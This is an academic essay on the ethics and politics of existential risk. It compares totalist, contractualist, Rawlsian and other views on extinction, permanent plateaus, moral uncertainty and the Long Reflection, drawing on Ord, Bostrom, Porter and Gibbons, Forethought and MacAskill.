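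| Source of the reason | Is extinction bad or wrong? | Is a permanent, decent plateau bad? | Does the loss outrank present needs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | Yes, if the future would be good | Yes, if a far larger future was likely | Usually |
| Harm to people alive at the time | Yes, if it harms them | No | Only if the risk is fairly high |
| Debt to earlier generations | Yes | No | Unclear |
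| Meaning in our own lives | Yes, if it comes soon | Mostly not | Up to a point |
| Humanity's final value | Yes | Not if humanity survives in the sense that matters | Unclear |
| Contractualism | Only through pain, death or trauma | No | Not because of future numbers |
| Thomism | Yes, if we cause it | No | Extremely important, but with no rate of exchange |
| Extreme suffering-focused view | Perhaps not, if painless | Perhaps better than expansion | No |

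### The deep future and present needs

Cremer and Kemp accept that people can care about existential risk because of civilisational virtues or obligations between generations, but say that such reasons explain only a concern with extinction and don't support strong longtermism. The table supports their view, with one qualification. Frick's argument does extend to the deep future, since it can apply to an extinction millions of years away, but it doesn't imply that nearly all value lies there.

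Steele points out that even if adding lives is morally neutral, enough extra lives can still offset losses to the living, which John Broome called greedy neutrality. In a 2022 talk, she concluded that predictions about future people matter morally even when we are deciding about people who exist now, and that the best way to resist longtermist demands is to challenge the empirical assumptions behind them. If she is right, rejecting totalism helps critics of longtermism less than many of them hope.

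But offsetting a sacrifice in this way only makes it *not worse* overall, whereas a totalist can say that the sacrifice makes things better, which gives us a reason to make it. A government that preferred to help the living could accept Steele's account of neutrality without choosing the worse outcome. Her argument weakens one objection to longtermism but doesn't provide the positive reason to accept it that Cremer and Kemp are asking for.

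Holt objects that reasoning like Ord's leads to demands without limit. Suppose that each century of civilisation is worth V and that the risk of extinction in each century is r. Humanity can then expect to last about 1/r centuries, so the expected value of the future is

V ÷ r

If the risk is one in six, as Ord estimates, the future is worth 6V. Permanently halving the risk raises that to 12V. Removing every human-made risk, which leaves only natural risks of about one in 10,000 per century, raises it to 10,000V. Each reduction makes the next one more valuable, so the remaining risk is never too small to be worth reducing. Holt takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the theory.

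Ord's example also bears on the plateau. One way to remove human-made risk, he says, would be to give up dangerous technology and spend our time gathering nuts and berries, writing poems and proving theorems. If V stays the same, this simple life is worth more than 1,600 times as much as carrying on as we are. Ord rejects the idea because he thinks humanity needs risky technologies to flourish. So he must expect V to be much higher with them, and this expectation, rather than the length of the future, makes giving them up look like a catastrophe.

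One could limit the demands by caring less about people the further away in time they are. Ord objects that if we discounted welfare at a fixed rate of 1 per cent a year, a family's older child would matter more than the younger one simply for having been born first. Schwitzgebel thinks we can avoid this absurdity. He cares about particular people and societies rather than dates, so he can treat both of his children equally. In Confucian ethics, people owe most to their close family, then to more distant relatives, neighbours and compatriots. Similarly, Schwitzgebel thinks it reasonable to care intensely about one's children, somewhat less about their children, and only dimly about descendants sixty generations on. Someone with this outlook will want to prevent extinction, but mostly for the sake of people in the next hundred years or so.

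### Moral uncertainty

Few people are certain that any of these theories is correct. Someone who thinks totalism is probably false may still give it a credence, or degree of belief, of 20 per cent. One common proposal is that she should treat moral theories like uncertain facts. She would work out how good each option is on each theory, multiply that by her credence in the theory, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

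Suppose, with invented figures, that she gives the other 80 per cent to a theory that counts only people now alive. A government can fund one of three programmes. Vaccines would save 1,000 lives. Safety research would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million. A combined programme would save 900 lives and reduce the risk by half as much as safety research would.

The research lowers the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million, which prevents 80 expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today. A totalist also counts the 10¹⁷ future people in Riedener's Survival, which adds a billion expected lives.

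| Programme | Score if only people now alive count | Totalist score | Total weighted by credence | Weighted total after rescaling each theory from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.80 |
| Safety research | 80 | about 1 billion | about 200 million | 0.20 |
| Combined programme | 940 | about 500 million | about 100 million | 0.85 |

In the fourth column research comes out well ahead, although she is 80 per cent confident in a theory on which it is the worst choice. It would still rank above the vaccines if she gave totalism only one chance in 10,000, and would fall below them only if her credence dropped to about one in a million. Philosophers use the term "swamping" for cases like this, where a theory that assigns vast values determines the outcome almost regardless of how plausible it is. Riedener notes a similar effect within a single outlook, where utilitarian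 reasoning will have a large influence on anyone who gives considerable weight to impartial welfare.

Swamping can also work against survival. Suppose she gives 21 per cent to an extreme suffering-focused theory on which those billion lives are as bad as the totalist thinks they are good, 20 per cent to totalism, and the remaining 59 per cent to the theory about people now alive. The research now scores about minus 10 million and becomes the worst option. A difference of one percentage point between two theories she thinks unlikely determines this result, and the theory she thinks most likely has no effect on it.

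A common reply is that the fourth column adds numbers that don't share a unit. Both theories count lives, but a life needn't score the same on each. One remedy is to normalise the theories, as in the last column, where the worst programme on each theory scores 0 and the best scores 1. The combined programme now comes first, because it scores nearly 1 on the theory about people now alive and 0.5 on the totalist theory.

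Normalising has drawbacks too. If the range depends on which options are available, an option that nobody would choose can change the result. For example, adding a plan to kill everyone would widen both theories' ranges, but the totalist's far more. After rescaling, the differences between the other programmes would nearly vanish on the totalist's theory, and the vaccines would come first. Fixing each theory's scale across all possible choices, instead of those on offer, avoids this problem, but then someone has to say which choices are possible. A totalist will also object that rescaling ignores her belief that far more is at stake in extinction than in almost anything else.

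Other approaches to moral uncertainty do not add up value across theories. One proposal treats the theories as parties in a parliament, which hold seats in proportion to one's credence in them and bargain over what to do. A party with few seats might win funding for safety research, because the others would give up little, but it could not take the whole budget. Another approach is to act on the theory one finds most plausible, though that means ignoring a serious moral danger whenever one's credence in it is slightly lower than in the alternative.

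The choice between these methods matters for the claim of convergence. If people who mostly reject totalism use unscaled totals, they will agree about safety research and may also count the plateau as a terrible loss. But they will agree because totalism's numbers determine the result, not because their own theories recommend it. With normalised scales or bargaining, their other beliefs keep some influence, and agreement is firmest about near-term extinction, which most of the theories already condemned. Cremer and Kemp draw a different lesson from moral uncertainty. Because every moral theory has implications that people find hard to accept, they think it is even more important to find out what a wider range of people would choose.

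## Can existential risk be a shared political concept, neutral between ethical theories?

A totalist, a Thomist and a contractualist can all support a programme that tracks asteroids, but a government that pays for it must justify the cost to citizens who hold none of these views. The philosopher John Rawls spent his later career asking how people who disagree about the purpose of life can justify laws to one another. His solution involves a different kind of neutrality from that of Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who let "value" mean whatever we care about.

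### Rawls's political conception

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, starts from the variety of religious, philosophical and moral views in modern democracies. He thinks this variety is permanent, because only the oppressive use of state power could make everyone agree. He calls a view a comprehensive doctrine if it covers much of what is valuable in life. Examples are Catholicism, utilitarianism and John Stuart Mill's liberalism. Rawls concludes that no such doctrine can be the public basis of a free society's institutions, since none will ever convince everyone.

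Rawls therefore proposes a political conception of justice, a moral conception that applies only to a society's main political, social and economic institutions. It is freestanding, meaning that people can state and defend it without first accepting a comprehensive doctrine. It draws on ideas familiar in a democracy, such as the idea that society should be a fair system of cooperation between free and equal citizens.

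In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) says that those who use political power in such a society must sincerely believe that other citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably accept their reasons. For example, Michael Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake for heresy, but nobody could reasonably expect him to accept that reason. Citizens may still argue from their religion or philosophy in public, as long as they also offer, in due course, reasons that others can share.

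An overlapping consensus exists when people with opposing doctrines support the same political conception for their own moral reasons. In Rawls's example, one person supports it because their faith teaches toleration, another because they follow Kant or Mill, and another because they think political values are sufficient by themselves.

A compromise of interests, or *modus vivendi*, is less stable. Rawls's example is religious toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when both believed that a ruler should suppress heresy. Each side would tolerate the other's faith only until it was strong enough to suppress it. Rawls distinguishes a consensus from a compromise by asking whether each group would still support the principle if that group became dominant.

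People can also condemn the same event without sharing any principle, as supporters of most ethical theories do with near-term extinction. They may then disagree about other cases.

### Testing "humanity's long-term potential"

Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, point out that Rawls never wrote about existential risk. His account concerns principles of justice, so applying it to the definition of a single concept requires some reconstruction. The following tests are one way to do it, though neither Rawls nor Porter and Gibbons propose them:

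- **Independence:** can people apply the concept without relying on a comprehensive doctrine?
- **Shared reasons:** when they call an event a catastrophe, can they give reasons that citizens with other doctrines could reasonably accept?
- **Consensus:** do people with opposing doctrines have moral reasons of their own to support the concept, and do they mean the same thing by it?
- **Stability:** would each group keep using it in the same way if that group became dominant?

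Ord's phrase "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" seems independent of any particular doctrine, but applying it can require a ranking of possible futures, which citizens will usually take from their comprehensive doctrines. For example, they can't decide whether the satellite war, which left humanity on a permanent but decent plateau, was an existential catastrophe until someone ranks the futures it ruled out. Rawls wants a political conception to be complete, so that its own values can settle nearly all the fundamental questions it covers. Otherwise, political values might become "puppets manipulated from behind the scenes by comprehensive doctrines". Cremer and Kemp have a similar fear about abstract definitions of existential risk.

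Shared reasons are easy to find for some cases. Anyone can object to an asteroid strike because it would kill them and everyone they love. But someone with a person-affecting view can understand a totalist's objection to the plateau and still reasonably reject it.

The phrase "humanity's long-term potential" is less successful at securing consensus. A totalist and a Benedictine monk can both adopt Ord's definition without agreeing on what that potential is, just as two voters can both promise to support the best candidate without agreeing on who that is.

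This also makes the agreement unstable. Suppose a government writes Ord's definition into law with everybody's approval, and totalists later win power. Without changing the definition, they could start treating the plateau as a disaster on the scale of extinction. The monk would then no longer have any reason to support the law.

Offering each group a reason from within its own doctrine, as Riedener does for Thomists, doesn't solve this. Rawls calls this kind of argument conjecture. He approves of it as long as speakers say openly that they don't assert the premises themselves, but he distinguishes it from public justification, which uses premises that everyone could accept. Conjecture can help people see that they can join a consensus, but there must already be something definite for them to agree on.

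### Porter and Gibbons's definition

Porter and Gibbons give a more definite definition, which they say follows the spirit of both Ord's definition and Rawls's theory. They define existential catastrophes as those that would "permanently destroy humanity's ability to develop and exercise our two moral powers". These powers, which come from Rawls, are the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good. The first is the ability to judge whether one's society is arranged fairly and to act on that judgement. The second is the ability to form a view of what is worth doing in life and to pursue it.

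According to Rawls, everybody has a fundamental interest in developing and using these powers. The monk wants to pray and the engineer wants to settle Mars, but both need to be able to form and pursue such aims. As Porter and Gibbons note, people plausibly can't do this if they are dead or permanently confined to a dystopia.

Porter and Gibbons also explain why Rawls's theory should treat existential risk as a matter of justice. Rawls imagines an "original position" in which representatives choose principles for their society without knowing their own religion, talents, social position or generation. They do know well-established general facts, including that asteroids, nuclear war and engineered pandemics could threaten humanity. They must choose principles that they would want every earlier generation to have followed, and no generation would want its predecessors to have carelessly left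 it facing a high risk of destruction. Rawls also accepts that meeting basic needs comes before the basic liberties, because people can't use their liberties otherwise. Porter and Gibbons conclude that the representatives would care greatly about reducing existential risk.

Porter and Gibbons explicitly deny that this argument is utilitarian, because its purpose is to protect each citizen's fundamental interests, starting with their lives. It doesn't involve adding up welfare. It also doesn't depend on concern for later generations, since people facing anything like Ord's one-in-six risk this century would want to reduce it for their own sake. Porter and Gibbons also argue that justice may not require democracy, but one can accept their definition without accepting that.

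The table applies the definition to particular cases. Porter and Gibbons give only the first two verdicts. The others come from applying their wording.

| Event | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|
| An asteroid, nuclear war or engineered pandemic kills everyone | Yes |
| Universal oppression from which humanity can never recover | Yes |
| A dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of escape | Not if "permanently" is literal |
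| Drugs leave everyone forever content but unable to question how they live | Yes |
| A permanent return to foraging | Not if people can meet their basic needs |
| A permanent, decent plateau on Earth | No |
| A permanently smaller population, equally well off | No |
| Everyone freely decides to have no children | Apparently yes |

This list omits many of the losses that matter most to a totalist, but it includes the contented, drugged population, which a totalist who values only pleasure might consider an excellent outcome. The definition therefore doesn't just shorten the totalist's list.

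Porter and Gibbons's definition has the same problem with the dictatorship as Bostrom's early definitions, but one can solve it without assigning a value to each future. Let p be the probability that humanity will still be able to develop and exercise the moral powers at some distant date, such as 10,000 years from now. An event is an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of p. If the dictatorship reduces p from 80 per cent to 1 per cent, it removes almost 99 per cent of it. Extinction removes all of it, and the satellite war may remove none. Porter and Gibbons don't propose this repair, and someone would still have to choose the date and the fraction. But unlike Greaves's formula, it doesn't measure events against the value of extinction, so the same events count as existential catastrophes even for people who think extinction would be good.

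A harder problem is what it means for *humanity* to have the ability. In a permanent caste society where a tenth of the population lives freely and owns the rest, some humans can still develop and exercise both powers, and the oppression isn't universal. Yet the argument from fundamental interests applies to every individual, so a definition based on it should presumably count this society as a catastrophe too.

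### Does a theory of justice need the concept?

Climate activists often warn of human extinction, but philosophers who write about climate justice rarely mention existential risk. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, tries to explain the difference. He defines existential risk as a threat of human extinction, which leaves open why extinction would be bad. Longtermists would agree that every risk that fits his definition is existential, but they would also include others.

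McLaughlin considers whether philosophers ignore extinction because climate change couldn't cause it. Ord finds it hard to see how even 13°C of warming could directly cause extinction. McLaughlin thinks this reasoning neglects indirect routes, such as wars or the simultaneous collapse of several social systems, though he doesn't claim that extinction is likely.

He thinks a better explanation is that theorists of climate justice usually assume some limit on acceptable warming and then ask how to share the burden of staying within it. One proposed limit is that climate change must not prevent anyone, now or later, from getting basic goods such as food, education and healthcare. Another is that it must not slow the reduction of global poverty. Warming would breach either limit long before it could threaten the species, so the question of extinction doesn't come up.

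These theories assume that everybody does their share, but states have not. McLaughlin therefore considers what role existential risk could play when people fail to comply. It might help explain what is wrong with causing climate change, either because humanity has value for its own sake or because our lives lose meaning without a human future. He has doubts about both ideas. For instance, many young people are anxious about the climate, but most haven't fallen into the paralysing despair that Scheffler's argument might lead us to expect.

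McLaughlin thinks the concept is more promising for justifying resistance. On Rawls's account, civil disobedience is public and peaceful, and those who engage in it accept punishment. The writer Andreas Malm argues that the scale of the climate threat justifies going further and sabotaging fossil-fuel infrastructure. McLaughlin doesn't settle whether Malm is right. He points out that serious injustice might justify uncivil protest even without a threat of extinction, and that appeals to an emergency can end up justifying anything.

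His explanation raises a difficulty for Porter and Gibbons. A just society already protects people's lives and liberties, so nuclear war and tyranny are unjust under Rawls's theory whether or not they are existential catastrophes. The concept of existential catastrophe adds that the loss is permanent. Permanence matters in practice because, as Porter and Gibbons say, nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time. But a concept used to mark permanent losses is more like "irreversible damage" in environmental law than a name for the worst thing that could happen.

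### How far agreement can reach

Perhaps people with different ethical doctrines can agree only about extinction. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, avoid the term "existential risk" because the line between existential risks other than extinction and ordinary changes in humanity's long-term course is unclear. They suggest that governments may be able to justify work against extinction to everyone, since extinction also threatens people alive today. They also cite a survey in which most legal professionals and laypeople thought that the law should protect future people much more than it does. This support is encouraging, but a majority can favor a policy without having a justification that the minority could accept. Wanting to protect future people also doesn't commit anyone to a view about settling space.

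Within a democracy, though, people may agree more firmly that permanent tyranny would be bad than that extinction would be. A follower of Benatar, who thinks that human lives aren't worth starting, may welcome a painless extinction but has reason to oppose a tyranny that makes those lives worse. The political conceptions that Rawls considers reasonable all include basic rights and liberties, so they all condemn tyranny.

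Totalists who join this consensus can still argue in public that the plateau would be a terrible loss, but they can't build that judgement into the shared concept. Rawls doubts that utilitarians can be reliable members of an overlapping consensus, because restricting some people's liberties might maximise welfare. Schmidt and Barrett mention Bostrom's question of whether preventing disaster might require a global surveillance state if people could make something as destructive as a nuclear weapon in a garage. A totalist might accept permanent surveillance, even without political freedom, to secure a vast future. On Porter and Gibbons's definition, that could itself be an existential catastrophe.

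Another objection is that nobody can call a future dystopian without some view of the good or of justice. A defender of the political concept can agree. Rawls wanted principles that don't depend on a comprehensive doctrine, but he never claimed to be neutral about justice, and he knew that people who reject free and equal citizenship would reject his principles. Ord counts a world permanently committed to a single fundamentalist religion as a catastrophe. On the political concept, whether it is one depends on how the world stays religious. If the state punishes anyone who leaves the faith, people can't revise their view of the good, but if everyone believes freely and could stop believing, humanity has kept both powers, however mistaken the religion may be. Someone who thinks the state should enforce the true faith will not find this distinction neutral.

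The two powers could also reflect a particular culture. McLaughlin worries that any account of what makes humanity valuable will include biased assumptions, and he finds signs of this in Frick's emphasis on rational thought and scientific knowledge. He also notes that many indigenous peoples have already suffered the cultural devastation and mass death that others fear for the species, and that focusing on humanity as a whole can make such losses seem less important. Porter and Gibbons's definition requires less than Frick's list, since a person can judge a division of land unfair without knowing any science. But it still describes people as individuals who form and pursue their own aims, and the destruction of a single people isn't an existential catastrophe under it.

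Rawls offers some evidence that people outside Western liberalism can accept political ideas of this kind. He cites the legal scholar Abdullahi Ahmed An-Na'im, who argues that Muhammad's earlier teachings, from Mecca, support constitutional government and equality between men and women. An-Na'im adds that non-Muslims may have their own reasons for agreeing, and Rawls calls this a perfect example of an overlapping consensus. The example shows that a doctrine can contain reasons to accept such ideas, but not how many of its followers those reasons will persuade.

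### Other countries and later generations

Rawls designed his theory for the citizens of one democratic society and built it from ideas in that society's public culture. Humanity as a whole has no such culture and no shared government. Rawls didn't want a world state, since he agreed with Kant that it would be either oppressive or torn by civil wars. He hoped to extend his theory to relations between states once it worked for a single society. Porter and Gibbons acknowledge that every existential risk crosses borders, and that Rawls's account of international justice may need revision too.

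Countries could conceivably reach an overlapping consensus. Each would support a ban on engineered pathogens for moral reasons from its own traditions, and would keep to the ban even if that country became strong enough to ignore it. But many would probably comply only while it suited them, which would make the ban a *modus vivendi*. They would also find it harder to agree on a definition. A one-party state might readily sign a treaty against extinction, but it is unlikely to accept a definition under which its own permanent rule could be a catastrophe. So an international definition might have to leave out tyranny, the risk about which citizens of a democracy may agree most firmly.

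Future generations can't take part in any agreement, although the original position is meant to represent them. Schmidt and Barrett report an argument by the political theorist Ludvig Beckman that present governments don't rule future people, because future people can repeal today's laws. This argument is much less reassuring about a permanent tyranny, whose victims can't repeal its laws. Those victims can also complain of injustice even if they would never have been born without the regime. Schmidt and Barrett note that many political philosophers think we owe it to future people not to bring them into existence in conditions where others will violate their rights.

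Extinction leaves no later victims, so contractualists again face the problem of merely possible people. Porter and Gibbons reply that duties to the future come from fair cooperation between generations, not from obligations to particular individuals. Passing on ever higher risks to one's successors violates that cooperation. This explains why a generation that dies in a catastrophe can blame earlier ones for negligence, but it doesn't explain what is unfair to the people who would have come afterwards. The political concept therefore gives strong reasons to prevent extinction, but little support for the longtermist claim that losing everyone is vastly worse than losing 99 per cent of people.

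### Doctrines that accept an end

Some people expect history to end, or would be glad if it did. Rawls, however, regards political society as cooperation that continues indefinitely, and writes that the idea that it will one day conclude its affairs is "foreign to the conception of political society". This might seem to rule out the view of a Christian who awaits the Last Judgement.

But Rawls is describing how citizens should think when they plan institutions together, not predicting how the world will end. The Christian can believe that God will end history and still vote to fund the asteroid programme. She can't ask citizens of other faiths to accept her prophecy as a reason to let the asteroid hit them. A follower of Benatar may have no children and try to persuade others to do the same, but releasing a virus that made everyone infertile would impose his doctrine on people who could reasonably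 reject it. Rawls discusses Quakers who publicly oppose war on religious grounds yet accept the laws of a constitutional democracy as legitimate. People who would welcome extinction could likewise accept laws against existential risk as legitimate.

If everyone freely decided to have no children, Porter and Gibbons's definition would seem to count that as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would permanently lose both moral powers. Rawls says families must raise enough citizens to maintain an enduring society. But a government could guarantee this only by forcing people to become parents, which would violate the liberties his theory protects. One could avoid the conflict by limiting existential catastrophe to losses that people suffer against their will. Finneron-Burns could accept that restriction, but Frick would have reason to object, because humanity's final value would be lost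 either way.

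## Can the question of what humanity's potential is be left until later?

Citizens who agree that extinction and tyranny are bad may never agree on whether to settle space, but perhaps they don't have to yet. Ord thinks humanity should deal with the dangers first and decide what to do with its future afterwards. If that works, nobody needs to say today what humanity's potential is, just as parents can keep a child safe without knowing what she will want to do with her life.

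### Ord's three steps

Ord described the plan in an interview with Andy Fitch of the Los Angeles Review of Books. The first step is to reach existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and will stay low. To reach it, humanity needs to get through the present dangers and also set up lasting safeguards, which Ord expects to require new institutions. He suggests, for example, reserving seats in legislatures for representatives of future generations.

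The second step is the Long Reflection, a period of collective deliberation about humanity's future that could last for centuries. Ord imagines a public conversation that people can choose to join while others get on with their own projects. Participants might discuss whether to let people alter their bodies in many different ways, how to govern settlements on other planets, and whether a constitution could keep separate civilisations from going to war. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes a version that lasts longer, from the research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. In that version, civilisation spends perhaps tens of thousands of years working out what is ultimately of value before deciding on anything irreversible, such as spreading to the stars.

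In the third step, humanity chooses a future and sets about achieving it. It needn't choose a single plan for everyone. Ord says it might be best to settle millions of worlds and let each one decide for itself. He calls present-day humanity "pluripotent", a word biologists use for cells that can still develop into many kinds of tissue.

Waiting would lose us only a very small share of the whole future. Ord estimates that we lose one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies each year. At that rate, 10,000 years of reflection would lose us about one part in 500,000. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive may consider the delay a greater loss. If Bostrom is right that new technology might let some of them live far longer, a long pause before altering human biology could deprive them of most of what they had to gain.

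In his 2013 paper, Bostrom argues for waiting because we may be confused about what is ultimately valuable and unable to imagine the best outcomes. If so, there is "great option value" in preserving, and ideally improving, our ability to recognise value and steer the future accordingly. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until we know more. Bostrom concludes that we should try to ensure that there will be a future humanity with great powers and an inclination to use them wisely, which means preventing existential catastrophe.

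An option is valuable only if whoever holds it will use it well. Imagine someone who fears that the future will contain so much suffering that extinction would be better. Bostrom's argument gives her a reason to keep humanity going anyway, since later generations can still choose extinction if they find that she was right. But the people in charge of such a future would probably either not care about the suffering or be unable to end it, so they would be unlikely to make that choice when she would most want them to.

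### Is the plan circular?

Cremer and Kemp object that we can't identify threats to our potential before we know what it is. Ord wants humanity to reach existential security first and then work out what its potential is during the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp ask how anyone would know until then which risks to reduce, or whether humanity had reduced them enough.

People who disagree about what future humanity should aim for can still agree to avoid a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp themselves consider this reply reasonable. They accept that almost nobody would want to live through a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike could rule out many plausibly good futures at once.

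Greaves's formula can make the reply more precise. We can call an event an agreed catastrophe if the loss exceeds the threshold on every theory of value that deserves to be taken seriously. This requires only a partial ranking of futures, in which some are better than others on all the theories and many pairs have no agreed order. Nearly every theory ranks a free and flourishing future above extinction and brutal tyranny, so an event that makes either of these outcomes almost certain will usually qualify. The satellite war won't, because some theories value the plateau almost as highly as expansion.

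Neither Ord nor Cremer and Kemp propose this test, but Cremer and Kemp recommend something similar. They want researchers to separate risks that look threatening under a wide range of values from those that look threatening only under a particular notion of potential.

The circularity objection is therefore no reason to delay tracking asteroids or securing nuclear weapons. Agreement isn't quite complete, since Benatar and others would not include painless extinction among the outcomes to avoid. A government that acts despite their disagreement is making a value judgement, but one that most people share.

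The objection is stronger against the idea that humanity could *complete* the first step before starting the second. Suppose that the risk of every agreed catastrophe has fallen almost to nothing. A totalist may say that humanity still isn't secure, because a war in orbit could confine it to Earth forever, while the Benedictine monk will say that it is secure. Ord's own list goes beyond the agreed catastrophes to include a permanent return to foraging, although whether a low-technology future could be good is just the kind of question that people might discuss in the Long Reflection. Anyone who declares that humanity has reached existential security in Ord's sense must already have answered that question.

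### Giving up technology for good

Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias into three kinds, according to whether the people living in them want them. Nobody wants the first kind, but people can't coordinate to escape it. In the second, a small group imposes its wishes on everyone else. In the third, which he calls a "desired dystopia", people want their world even though it falls far short of what they could have had. One of his examples is a world that gives up further technological progress. Counting that world as a catastrophe is odd if humanity hasn't yet decided what its potential is.

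Ord could defend the example by saying that the problem is the permanence of the decision, not the way of life. If people alive now gave up technology irrevocably, they would prevent later generations from choosing differently. A halt of a century or two would not do this if people kept the knowledge needed to restart. The same reasoning counts against rushing to redesign human biology or divide up the galaxy, and Ord wants those decisions to wait as well. His desired dystopias also include a world of unfeeling machines, where people go too far with technology.

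This defence covers only decisions that people make too early. Suppose instead that humanity holds its Long Reflection, everyone who wants to speak does so, and after 500 years nearly all of them decide to renounce further technology forever. If their decision settles what humanity's potential was, then no world that people choose after proper reflection can be a dystopia, and renunciation is a catastrophe only if they choose it hastily. If they could still be wrong, then humanity's potential doesn't depend on what they decide, and anyone who calls their world a dystopia is relying on a view of that potential.

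Ord appears to think the answers reached in the Long Reflection could be wrong, since he told Fitch that mistaken ones might "squander some of our potential". He is cautious about calling renunciation such a mistake, saying only that preserving humanity forever as it is now *may* waste most of what it could achieve. Perhaps he means only that giving up technology might turn out to be a catastrophe, which is enough to make it a risk. Someone who thinks that space settlement would corrupt humanity could list a permanent commitment to settling space as a risk for the same reason. Ord's method allows both, but his examples mostly reflect the worry that humanity will achieve too little.

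### Surveillance

Cremer and Kemp also doubt that humanity can reduce existential risk without choosing between conflicting values. Ord writes that if "we" steer humanity to safety, we will have time to think, and they ask who "we" are. The COVID-19 pandemic was a far smaller crisis than the ones Ord has in mind, and it still divided people over what a good society should do. They add that keeping options open doesn't avoid the problem, because people want to keep open only options that might be worth taking. Ord, for example, does not want to preserve the option of what he calls a world in chains.

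Cremer and Kemp's example is Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", his argument that a world where almost anyone could cause mass destruction would need very extensive policing and surveillance. An authoritarian state could take over such a system, and Cremer and Kemp say some people will find the idea appealing and others appalling.

An invented example shows why agreement about catastrophes doesn't settle the matter. Without surveillance, the chance of extinction is 10 per cent and the chance of permanent tyranny is 1 per cent. With it, the chance of extinction falls to 2 per cent, but the chance of tyranny rises to 6 per cent. If neither happens, people have a free future worth 100. Extinction is worth 0 and tyranny is worth t. The expected values are then

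without surveillance: 0.89 × 100 + 0.01 × t

with surveillance: 0.92 × 100 + 0.06 × t

so surveillance changes the expected value by 3 + 0.05t. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is exactly as bad as extinction sets t at 0 and gains 3 from surveillance. Someone who thinks it much worse, with t at −100, loses 2. They agree that both outcomes are terrible and that a free future is far better than either, yet they should vote in opposite ways. A partial ranking leaves out just what they need, namely how extinction compares with tyranny and by how much. The Long Reflection might eventually tell them, but the decision about surveillance comes first.

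Even the Long Reflection would require some enforcement. If people are to decide together whether to spread to the stars, somebody has to stop an impatient country or company from leaving first, and a body strong enough to do that for thousands of years could itself become a tyranny. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, records a related doubt about whether it makes sense to divide humanity's strategy into two distinct stages, with one taking precedence over the other.

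### More than an "OK outcome"

Putting security first is close to Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that we should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", one without an existential catastrophe. Forethought tests the rule with a case in which a strong world government would reduce this century's risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero. It would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every later time.

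Forethought splits the effect of an action into two parts:

ΔEV = (Pₓ − P₀) × K₀ + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K₀)

Here ΔEV is the change in expected value, Pₓ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe if one takes the action, and Kₓ is the expected value of the future if one takes it and avoids catastrophe. P₀ and K₀ are the same quantities without the action. If K₀ is 100, the world government adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 by reducing the risk of catastrophe and subtracts 5 by making the future worse if we avoid catastrophe, for a net loss of 4. Someone following Bostrom's rule would still choose the world government, because a 5 per cent loss isn't drastic enough to be an existential catastrophe.

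Bostrom said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. He also raised the possibility that many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually approach the best possible course. If so, we could safely leave the question of humanity's potential until later, since any decent society that survived would find the answer and act on it.

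Forethought doubts that the question can be left until later. A dictator with permanent power might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid arguments that could change his mind. Even without a dictator, groups with different values might divide up space, with some using their share well and others filling theirs with temples to their god. The future could then have almost any value between worthless and ideal, depending on how much each group gets.

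Forethought also thinks the time for deciding may be short. It estimates that lock-in, a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave, is at least as likely this century as extinction. For example, a dictator who seizes power for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and by then have advanced AI that can enforce his rule indefinitely. Star systems may also be much easier to defend than to attack, so the first groups to claim them might keep them forever.

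If this is right, humanity can't keep the question open just by staying alive. Forethought suggests clauses under which major treaties lapse unless governments renew them, and a temporary ban on settling space or acquiring resources there. Both fit Ord's plan well, since they postpone decisions without specifying how to make them. But Forethought wants to replace Maxipok with a rule under which people should also "improve any lock-ins that do occur", and nobody can improve one without a view about which arrangements are better. Even the verdict on the world government depends on such a view. Someone who doesn't value diversity for its own sake, and therefore estimates the permanent loss at 0.5% instead of 5%, would find that the government does more good than harm.

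### A good place to stop on the way

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) separates Surviving, the chance of avoiding a future of roughly zero value, from Flourishing, how good the future will be if we avoid one. As an illustration close to his own views, he supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and that a surviving humanity will achieve only 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. Removing all risk to survival would gain 0.2 × 10 = 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Ensuring that survival leads to the best feasible future would gain 0.8 × 90 = 72 per cent, or 36 times as much.

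MacAskill says that we should act as if we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to a particular vision now would be a great mistake. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that even as a moral philosopher he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

But his figure of 10 per cent isn't neutral. Forethought's article on Maxipok describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy, free lives, war has ended, and the Earth is a natural paradise. MacAskill thinks the step from today's world to such a society might be very small compared with the step from there to the best feasible future. Many people would be satisfied with the first step. Suppose someone thinks the common-sense utopia has 90 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, and expects to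 get it if humanity survives. For her, removing the risk to survival gains 0.2 × 90 = 18 per cent, and perfecting the future gains only 0.8 × 10 = 8 per cent. MacAskill expects the best future to be vastly better than what most people would ask for, though he doesn't claim to know what it is.

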